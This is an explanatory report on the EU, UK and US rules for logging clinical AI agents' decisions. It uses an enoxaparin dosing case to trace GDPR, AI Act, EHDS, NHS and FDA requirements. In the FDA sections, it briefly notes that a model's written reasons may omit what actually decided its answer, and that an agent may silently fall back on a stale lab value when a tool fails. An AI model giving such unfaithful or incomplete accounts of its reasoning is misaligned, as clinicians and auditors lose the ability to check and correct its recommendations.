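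Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may keep only the personal data they need for their purpose. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) recommends logging a hash of each personal value instead of the value itself. The paper acknowledges that an auditor could no longer reconstruct the decision once the original data was gone. In the enoxaparin case, the hospital would lose the creatinine value of 1.1, which is the only number that explains the dose.

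Hospitals have less damaging ways to reduce the data they keep. They can limit what the agent retrieves, so that less patient data reaches the log. They can also keep the full text for a fixed period and after that only the versions, hashes and outcome. The right length for that period depends on legal retention periods and on how late a patient can sue. Even a log without any text can reveal information through the size of its entries. An unusually large entry may indicate a scan or a long clinical note, so *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes evidence entries of a fixed size.

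The GDPR also lets people ask an organisation to erase their data. A hospital can often refuse to erase a decision record, for instance because the law requires the record or someone needs it for a legal claim. When the hospital has to comply, deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. There are two common solutions.

One way to let the hospital delete a patient's text without breaking the chain is to keep the text outside it and store only the text's hash inside. After deletion, an auditor could still see that the agent read something at 09:12, but not what it was. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) uses this approach but leaves open whether it satisfies the GDPR in a particular case. The remaining hash may still be linked to a person, especially if it is stored next to a patient number.

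The other is to encrypt each patient's text with a separate key and destroy the key on request. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable. *Agent Flight Recorder* warns that if software derives the individual keys from a master key, deleting one achieves nothing, because anyone with the master key can recalculate it. The paper also does not claim that destroying keys meets the legal requirement. Neither solution affects an unencrypted copy kept by the AI vendor, so the hospital's contract has to cover that copy.

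Handling erasure requests can create a privacy problem. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for storing too much information about those requests in its logs.

Access limits protect the data that the hospital decides to keep. In MedLog, the software that reports events can add to the log but cannot read it, so someone who broke into the agent could not use its connection to the log to browse other patients' records. Noori and colleagues also recommend keeping the log separate from the legal medical record, limiting access by role and recording who opens it. Very few people need to search the full text of every patient's decisions, and allowing it gives staff a new way to look up people they know.

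## What do European and British rules require?

The EU's AI Act will require most clinical AI systems to log events automatically, but it does not specify what a clinical log must contain. For AI in medical devices, the requirement does not apply until 2 August 2028. Britain has no equivalent law, and its standards focus on finding and controlling hazards rather than recording individual decisions.

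### How clinical AI becomes high-risk

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording together.

The Act's main duties on data and logs apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

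1. It is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The list includes the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and its sister regulation for laboratory tests, the IVDR.
2. That law requires an independent organisation to assess the product before it goes on sale.

Under the MDR, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an independent assessor, called a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices are therefore automatically high-risk. The exceptions are devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as some in the lowest risk class.

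Whether an agent counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An agent sold to recommend anticoagulant doses is a medical device, whereas one that only books colonoscopies generally isn't.

A hospital can take on the provider's duties by changing an AI system's intended purpose. Suppose it connects a general-purpose chatbot to its EHR and instructs the chatbot to recommend doses. If this makes the system high-risk, the hospital becomes the provider under Article 25. The original provider must normally give the hospital documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. In that case, the hospital could have to give regulators evidence that only the chatbot's developer has.

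The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI built into a device only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. For example, software that dims an infusion pump's screen to save power would not count, but software that adjusts the flow would. The change does not affect AI systems that are themselves medical devices.

A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services. A provider can claim an exemption by arguing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but must document that assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

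### The duties on data and logs

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Manage the quality of training, validation and test data |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13(3)(f) | Provider | Where relevant, describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market |
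| 19 | Provider | Keep logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26(4) | Deployer | Ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 10 covers the data developers use to build and test a model. Developers must consider where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what it is supposed to measure and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the setting where people will use the system.

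The amended Act also makes it easier to investigate bias once a system is in use. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons for each change, a new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers because their actions can also cause bias. A hospital could use ethnicity data to check whether an agent's doses are systematically too low for one ethnic group, provided that no other data would be sufficient.

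The patient data that an agent reads at work comes under Article 26(4) instead. The Act defines input data as data that the system is given or acquires directly, so the results of an agent's own searches count. The article's requirement that input data be "sufficiently representative" is a standard for datasets and is hard to apply to one patient's blood test. In the enoxaparin case, the creatinine of 1.1 was relevant, and the hospital had no reason at 09:12 to think it was wrong. Article 26(4) does not require the hospital to record which version the agent read or to tell the agent about the correction.

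The minimum retention period for logs can end long before a clinical dispute begins. Suppose a provider puts an agent on the market in September 2028 and it recommends a harmful dose in March 2029. The provider must keep the technical documentation until September 2038, but the minimum period for the logs ends in September 2029. If the patient complains in 2031, an investigator could still find out how the agent was designed, but the logs of what it did may have been deleted.

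Six months is only a minimum. Articles 19 and 26(6) require a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and other EU or national law, especially on data protection, may set a different one. A provider could hardly justify six months for an agent that manages long-term treatment, but the Act does not specify how long would be enough.

Each party's duty also covers only the logs "under its control". The provider and the hospital must keep the logs they hold, but these two articles don't require either to obtain logs it lacks. The developer of the underlying language model may hold the only copy of the written reasoning without being the provider of the medical system. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Hospitals are not parties to that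 agreement, so they still need their own contract terms.

Article 21 gives access to regulators only. Patients and their lawyers have to use other law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

None of these duties requires a system to give identical answers each time it receives the same input. Article 15 requires a system's accuracy and robustness to remain consistent throughout its life, and the MDR already requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability in line with its intended use. A provider could reasonably argue that an agent meets both requirements if its recommendations stay within safe limits, even when the wording or cited evidence varies between runs.

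### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12(3) lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The table shows what these logs must contain and the closest equivalent in the enoxaparin case.

| Required for remote biometric identification | Equivalent for the enoxaparin agent |
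|---|---|
| The start and end of each use | When the agent ran |
| The reference database used | The edition of the dosing guideline |
| The input data that produced a match | The creatinine of 1.1 |
| The people who verified the result | The doctor who approved the dose |

For clinical AI, Article 12 requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or have changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not list any of the items on the right.

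A vendor that logged only error messages and daily totals would have trouble showing that its logs met the first purpose. An agent that bases a dose on an incorrect blood test may produce no error message, so nobody could detect the risk without knowing what the agent had read. This is a good argument for logging inputs, but a vendor could interpret the article differently, so a hospital that wants the full input text should require it in the contract.

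The rules on human review have a similar gap. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, but it does not require anyone to record that an overseer did so, or why.

### The two draft logging standards

EU product law often sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites it as a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a product which complies with it also meets the legal requirements it covers. Two standards on AI logging are in preparation:

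| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | International standards organisations ISO and IEC | European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC |
| Scope | Capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems | Terms, requirements and guidance for logging, written to support the AI Act |
| Stage | Final draft by June 2026 | Public enquiry since 28 May 2026 |
| Forecast European publication | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

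Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO and IEC develop the technical content, and the European standard builds on it and shows which legal requirements each part covers. Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026, and neither is specific to healthcare.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12. Logs must allow an authority or provider to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is much narrower than reconstructing the decision about one patient. A log without the creatinine value could still show that the enoxaparin agent was the approved version and was doing its approved job.

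Other parts of the draft, which CEN may still change, are more useful for a clinical audit. The draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen, which could cover a laboratory result that never arrived. Providers would have to keep reassessing which events to log and examine each hazardous situation they had identified. If the possible harm was irreversible, they would have to keep logs for as long as it takes to identify the harm and attribute it. A stroke can cause irreversible harm, so this rule could require the provider of an AI agent for anticoagulation to keep logs for much longer than six months.

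CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including a user's request and its outcome, a software error, unusual input, a suspected attack, a gradual change in the model's performance and a human intervention. If a doctor asked the agent for a dose, both the request and the recommendation should therefore be logged.

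The draft is less clear about what each log entry should contain. *EU AI Act* (2025), a December 2025 summary of the draft by the German engineering association VDE, lists mostly details about errors and how the system handled them, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft gives a sample data format in an annex but doesn't require a fixed one, so two vendors could both comply and still produce logs that a hospital can't easily combine.

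The introduction to the 2025 draft justifies this flexibility by saying that developers often cannot know which events matter until a system is running. That is true of model drift and unexpected uses, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the inputs to a treatment recommendation, because their importance is obvious in advance.

### When the duties start

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing gives the old and new dates:

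| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed that the start date depend on when standards and guidance became available, but the legislators chose fixed dates. In the recitals, they cite the late arrival of standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. If CEN publishes the European logging standard on schedule, providers of triage systems will have about six months to apply it, and device manufacturers will have about 14. Some triage products are also medical devices, and for those it is safer to plan for the earlier date.

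Article 111 also generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. An investigator in 2029 may therefore find that the AI Act did not require logs for an older agent. Hospitals buying agents now can't rely on the Act for logs and have to ask for them.

### The dispute over double regulation

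Manufacturers of AI medical devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and the MDR or IVDR. The trade association MedTech Europe campaigned for any AI requirements to be built into the device rules instead. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the device rules are already rigorous, and that a second set adds paperwork and could delay patients' access to new technology without making devices safer.

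The European Parliament supported this approach in March 2026, proposing to move the device laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Article 2 applies only a few of the Act's provisions to products in Section B, and these do not include the articles on logs, input data and retention. Any similar requirements would have had to come from the device rules.

The main disagreement was over whether that would have weakened the protection. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argued that safeguards such as human oversight and logging would remain, and that notified bodies would check them under the device rules. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, objected that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk duties, and that copying requirements into the device rules would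 not make up for the loss.

Health Action International had the stronger case on logs. The device rules contain no general requirement for automatic logging like the one in Article 12, so moving devices to Section B would have removed an existing requirement before anyone had written a replacement. MedTech Europe's proposal would make sense if the replacement took effect at the same time and was at least as strict.

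The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules, and its position prevailed in the political agreement of 7 May 2026. Industrial AI, by contrast, obtained an exemption. To reduce duplication, manufacturers may keep a single set of documentation for both laws and use their existing quality management system.

Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission may also limit specific AI Act duties where an Annex I law already gives equal or better protection, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start for devices.

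This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provider's duties to build logging into the system and keep the logs. It does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to keep the logs it controls. The Commission would also have difficulty limiting Article 12 while the device rules have no equivalent.

A pending reform could change this again. The European Commission (2025) proposed revising the MDR and IVDR (COM(2025) 1023) to simplify rules that it considers bad for innovation and the supply of devices. The proposal would also amend the list in Annex I of the AI Act, as its full title indicates (European Economic and Social Committee, 2026). According to Taylor Wessing, the device rules would become the main framework, and the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

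The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, opposes the change. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned in September that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act with little public attention. Both sides have a financial interest, because manufacturers pay for product assessments and testing companies carry them out.

RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council must also agree to the reform. Until it becomes law, devices remain due to come under both sets of rules from August 2028.

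### Can a patient demand an explanation?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

However, the right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. A patient whom triage software placed too low in the queue could invoke it, but the woman who received too much enoxaparin could not, because a dosing agent is high-risk only as a medical device. The same is true of most software that reads scans, predicts sepsis or recommends treatment. The exclusion is odd, since these systems can harm a patient as seriously as triage software can.

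The GDPR may help some of these patients. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision uses health data, the organisation generally needs the person's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her personal data had been used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough,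 but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. An AI vendor's claim of secrecy therefore does not automatically justify refusing an explanation.

For an AI agent, the court's suggestion resembles the test of removing the kidney result and rerunning the case. A hospital could use such a test to tell a patient that the agent would have recommended half the dose if the creatinine had been 2.1. The hospital would need the original input and access to the same model to say this honestly.

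Most clinical recommendations fall outside Article 22 because a doctor approves them, but that approval must be more than a formality. In an earlier credit case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it when deciding. If doctors approve nearly everything an agent recommends, a patient could argue that the recommendations are themselves automated decisions. How far the credit ruling extends to clinical advice is unsettled.

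Patients have other rights under Article 15 even when a doctor made the decision. They can request a copy of their personal data, which may include much of the decision record. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a bank customer asked who had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not normally to the names of the employees who searched on the bank's instructions. By the same reasoning, a patient could ask when and why an agent had consulted their record. The hospital can explain why only if it logged the purpose.

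### The European Health Data Space

A separate law will require better access logs in EHRs. The European Health Data Space Regulation, (EU) 2025/327, requires EHR systems to include a standard logging component. For each access to patient data, or group of accesses, it has to record at least:

- the healthcare provider or other party that accessed the data;
- the specific person or people who did so;
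- the categories of data;
- the date and time;
- where the data came from.

The system must also include tools for analysing the log or be able to connect to software that does.

This would improve on an access log that shows only a shared service account, because the hospital would have to identify a person. But the list does not distinguish that person from an AI agent working on their behalf, and it does not include the value or version of the data. An entry showing that a doctor accessed results from the hospital's own laboratory at 09:12 could meet this minimum without showing whether the creatinine was 1.1 or 2.1, or whether software had fetched it.

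These requirements apply from 26 March 2029 to systems that handle patient summaries and prescriptions, and from 26 March 2031 to those that handle medical images, discharge reports and test results, including kidney results.

The regulation also gives patients the right to see who viewed their data through its access services for health professionals, when they viewed it, and which data they saw. This information must remain available for at least three years after each access. If the maker of a high-risk AI product claims that it works with the standard EHR components, the product must also meet the relevant technical requirements.

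### British safety standards and NHS guidance

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, although a British company that sells an AI system in the EU must comply with it. In England, the closest thing to a general requirement for clinical software is a pair of safety standards mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them.

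Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, to oversee a risk management process. The manufacturer and the hospital each produce a hazard log and a safety case, which argues from evidence that the system is safe enough to use.

A hazard log is very different from a log of an agent's actions. It lists what could go wrong, how serious that would be and what reduces the risk. The enoxaparin case might produce this entry:

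| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent recommends a dose based on a result that the laboratory later corrects |
| Possible harm | Serious bleeding |
| Controls | A correction triggers a review of the dose; the agent logs the version of each result |
| Evidence | A test in which staff correct a result after the agent has read it |

Neither standard defines a decision record or requires a copy of everything an AI model reads. But once a hospital lists such a record as a safety control in its hazard log, it has to show that the control works, so the hazard log is a practical place to introduce a requirement to keep one. The standards also require organisations to record safety incidents after a system goes live and to reassess the risks when it changes. For an AI agent, a new version of the underlying model should count as a change.

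NHS England's most detailed guidance on generative AI covers ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The guidance, published in April 2025, requires an assessment of the risks to patients' privacy and compliance with both safety standards. Clinicians must check the output, and organisations must monitor the product's performance after introducing it. Software that does more than transcribe, for example by summarising the consultation, is likely to be a medical device.

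These rules are sensible for a tool whose output a clinician can compare with a conversation they have just had. They are less suited to an agent that makes 27 queries before recommending a drug, because a doctor can't check those queries by reading the recommendation. The guidance also sets no standard format for recording each AI output and what the clinician did with it.

The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a checklist for NHS buyers, covers logs more directly. Buyers using the 2021 version ask suppliers to confirm that they have defined their logging requirements and have audit trails of access. Like ordinary EHR logs, these trails need not show what the AI read.

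### The British medicines regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain, including those that use AI. Since June 2025, its rules on monitoring products after sale have required manufacturers to collect information about their devices in use and to report serious incidents within 15 days. A manufacturer may need good logs to investigate an incident, but the rules do not list what an AI system must record.

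The MHRA is working on more specific rules. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, which asked for evidence that winter and was due to make recommendations in 2026. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how existing rules apply to new products. One project in its pilot examined ways to monitor AI tools across several hospitals. Such monitoring needs consistent data from each site, so it could lead to common logging requirements. Neither the commission nor the Airlock can impose those requirements, which would need new regulations.

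British patients have data protection rights similar to those in the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that allow more automated decisions but keep tighter limits on those using health data. People affected by a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement can obtain information about it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. As in the EU, these rules usually don't apply when a doctor genuinely reviews a recommendation, so a hospital that relies on that review should be able to show that it happened.

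## What does the US medical device regulator require?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require AI systems to keep a record of each clinical decision. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support from FDA's device rules. Manufacturers of software that FDA regulates must document how they design, test and change it, and must report serious injuries. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI that touches on reproducibility and audit logs but proposes no policy.

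### Which decision support is exempt

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
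3. Its purpose is to support health care professionals, or give them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The exemption excludes software that analyses a signal, such as an agent that interprets the trace from a heart monitor. This rule does not exclude an agent that reads a creatinine value in the chart, because the laboratory has already turned the signal into a result. The exemption also covers only recommendations to professionals, so software that advises patients cannot use it. The same wording probably excludes an agent that places orders by itself, because nobody receives a recommendation.

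Whether software is exempt depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do, which FDA judges largely from its design, labelling and marketing. A product that displays its sources clearly would not lose the exemption just because busy doctors approve its advice without reading them.

### What the clinician must be able to review

FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised on 6 January 2026. To meet the fourth, it expects the software or its labelling to give the clinician:

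- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for;
- the input data it needs, with how to obtain that data, why it matters and what quality it must have;
- a plain-language description of the logic, the data or evidence behind it, and the results of validation studies;
- the relevant facts about this patient, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

For the enoxaparin recommendation, the screen might show the woman's age and weight, her creatinine of 1.1 and when it was measured, the formula for kidney clearance, and the rule that halves the daily dose when clearance is below 30 mL/min. A doctor could check all that in a minute. The FDA generally does not extend the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, where the doctor would not have time to check.

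A language model makes the logic harder to show. Its vendor can describe how the system generally works and how often it is right, but not how it weighed a particular patient's findings, and the model's written reasons may omit what decided the answer. The vendor can show the logic more easily if the model only gathers the inputs and a published formula produces the dose.

The 2026 revision is more open to risk scores and relaxes the limit on software that recommends a single treatment. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific treatment instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Because this is enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, and FDA could change its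 approach without a new law. The enoxaparin agent's vendor might have trouble relying on this policy, because several anticoagulants can treat a clot. The vendor would have to argue that the doctor had already chosen the drug and that only one dose was right.

To be exempt from FDA regulation, software must let a clinician review the basis of a recommendation, but it doesn't have to keep a record of that basis. The agent could meet this requirement by displaying the creatinine of 1.1 at 09:12 without saving it. A doctor who reopened the screen after the laboratory's correction might then see 2.1. Exempt software is also not subject to FDA's rules on quality systems and injury reports, although HIPAA's rules on access logs still apply. The exemption therefore encourages vendors to make advice checkable at the bedside without giving them a reason to keep it checkable a year later. A hospital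 can close much of this gap by contractually requiring the vendor to save what the clinician saw each time.

### What manufacturers of regulated devices must record

FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. FDA cleared UpDoc, which does use generative AI, on 23 December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising. An auditor could rerun the protocol on the same inputs and expect the same answer, but could not safely assume this if the language model made the decision.

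Three sets of rules produce most of the records on such devices.

**Quality systems.** Since February 2026 the Quality Management System Regulation, 21 CFR Part 820, has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Manufacturers must document a device's design, software validation, changes and complaints. They must keep these records for the device's lifetime, or for two years after release if that is longer. If the hospital complained about the enoxaparin dose, the manufacturer would have to record the complaint and any corrective action. An investigator could also find out which tests the released version had passed. But the regulation does not require the device to save the creatinine value it used.

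The regulation also does not fit generative AI well. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the regulation requires verification after release when the manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change.

**Injury reports.** Under 21 CFR Part 803, a hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a serious injury. If the patient died, the hospital must also tell FDA. The manufacturer generally has 30 calendar days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA. Both must keep files on these events for at least two years.

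Part 803 requires people to report what they know, but the duty starts only when someone suspects the device. If the chart does not show that software proposed the enoxaparin dose, the hospital may treat the bleed as an ordinary complication and report nothing. If the chart shows only the corrected creatinine, the hospital may report that the agent failed to use a result it never received. Part 803 does not require the software to log the information people would need to avoid these errors.

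A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a device. It can avoid this for certain changes by including a **predetermined change control plan** in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without another application if it implements them exactly as planned, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

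These plans are voluntary, but they are useful to auditors. For example, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain a sepsis model on new data if its sensitivity stays above 90%. An auditor could then check whether a particular update was within the plan and passed the test. The decision record still has to identify the version that assessed a particular patient, because the plan does not include that information.

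FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025, is draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle, and it includes an example of a model card. Vendors sometimes cite it as a requirement, but it is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation" and contains only nonbinding recommendations. If finalised, it would represent FDA's current thinking but still impose no legal duty.

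### Why Part 11 does not cover ordinary bedside use

Vendors also advertise AI audit trails as compliant with 21 CFR Part 11. This 1997 rule sets the conditions under which FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, time-stamped audit trails showing when operators created, changed or deleted a record, and it prohibits changes from obscuring the earlier information. A laboratory system that worked this way would still hold the creatinine of 1.1 after the correction, which helps explain why the rule appeals to people who design AI logs.

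Part 11 applies only to records that other FDA rules require and to electronic records submitted to FDA under the laws it administers. It does not cover ordinary patient charts, which hospitals keep for other reasons.

| Electronic record | Does Part 11 apply? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's file on a complaint about the agent | Yes, because Part 820 requires the file |
| The hospital's file on a device injury | Yes, because Part 803 requires the file |
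| The agent's output in a trial of a new anticoagulant | Yes, if it belongs to the records FDA requires of the trial |
| The agent's recommendation in routine care | No |

Even in clinical trials, FDA said in 2018 guidance that it does not intend to assess whether hospitals' EHR systems comply with Part 11.

A hospital can still require a Part 11 audit trail in a contract, and Part 11 is a reasonable standard for detecting changes. But it was written for people entering data, so the hospital should separately ask for the text the model received. A vendor could advertise a product as having a Part 11 audit trail because it logs every edit a doctor makes to the recommendation, even if it keeps none of the agent's inputs.

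### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA states that it does not set out expectations for future applications, even proposed ones. FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. That guidance could take years. Covington notes that FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

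**Activity and consequence.** The paper suggests assessing risk on a grid. One axis is how independently a function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis has four levels, which the enoxaparin case can illustrate:

| Level of activity | In the enoxaparin case |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | The agent reports a kidney clearance of 40 mL/min |
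| Action-directing information | It recommends 60 mg twice a day |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | It prepares an order that a doctor must approve |
| Autonomous action | It places the order itself |

Risk depends on more than autonomy. In the paper's examples, an agent that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks as high-risk even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive, and a chat that begins with general information may become directive.

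The grid is a sensible way to decide how much evidence a product needs, and the same reasoning could help decide how detailed its logs should be, but the grid is still vague. Covington notes that the paper does not settle which functions are devices, how the grid relates to FDA's three existing device classes, or how much scrutiny would apply in each part of the grid. The paper also does not change the exemption for decision support, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

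Under benchmarks R.1 and A.1, a manufacturer would test its device before sale on ten elements, chosen according to the device's use and risk, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. One way to do this is shadow deployment, where the device runs in a live hospital but nobody uses its outputs in care. The FDA wants these tests to cover the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

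Element R.1 covers robustness, reliability and reproducibility. The tests would repeat the same input, rephrase it, change the order of the information and extend the conversation. Manufacturers would set the pass marks in advance. Measuring reproducibility, as R.1 proposes, is realistic because commercial models often produce different outputs in identical runs.

If manufacturers published the results, R.1 would help auditors too. Suppose the enoxaparin agent had given the same dose in 99% of repeated runs before sale. If a hospital later reran a disputed case 100 times and the dose changed in 30 runs, it would know that the case was unusually unstable or that the product had changed. But R.1 uses test cases, so auditors cannot use it to find out what the agent read about a real patient.

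Element A.1 covers whether agents plan within safe limits, notice when a tool has failed, and stop for human approval before an irreversible action. A tester can hardly judge this from the final answer. If a query for kidney results fails and the agent uses last month's value instead, its recommendation may look normal. Manufacturers would need a log of each tool call to run the test. They could keep this logging on in hospitals, but the paper does not require it.

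FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at the time of authorisation if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for declining performance. FDA also asks whether other AI agents could do some of the monitoring.

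Innolitics strongly supports the trade, arguing that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is a good one for products that change often, though Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to device companies and has campaigned for the idea since 2024. The trade also exposes patients to failures that a study might have caught first. Lenz doubts that FDA will adopt it widely, because earlier guidance allowed a similar trade and the agency has been reluctant to use it.

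The trade also depends on good records, because clinicians cannot review real inputs unless someone has stored them. A manufacturer that kept only recommendations could not carry out that part of the monitoring. A sample may miss a decision that a patient later disputes, so FDA could require complete records for high-risk decisions and let reviewers sample from those.

**Updates by another company.** Many devices will rely on a language model from an outside developer, who may update it without the device manufacturer's involvement. In question 24 of its paper, FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and assess such updates, and the paper mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. For changes in general, FDA is considering approaches ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation in advance. A change control plan could cover some changes,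 but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that these plans suit changes a manufacturer can specify beforehand, which is difficult when another company decides what changes and when.

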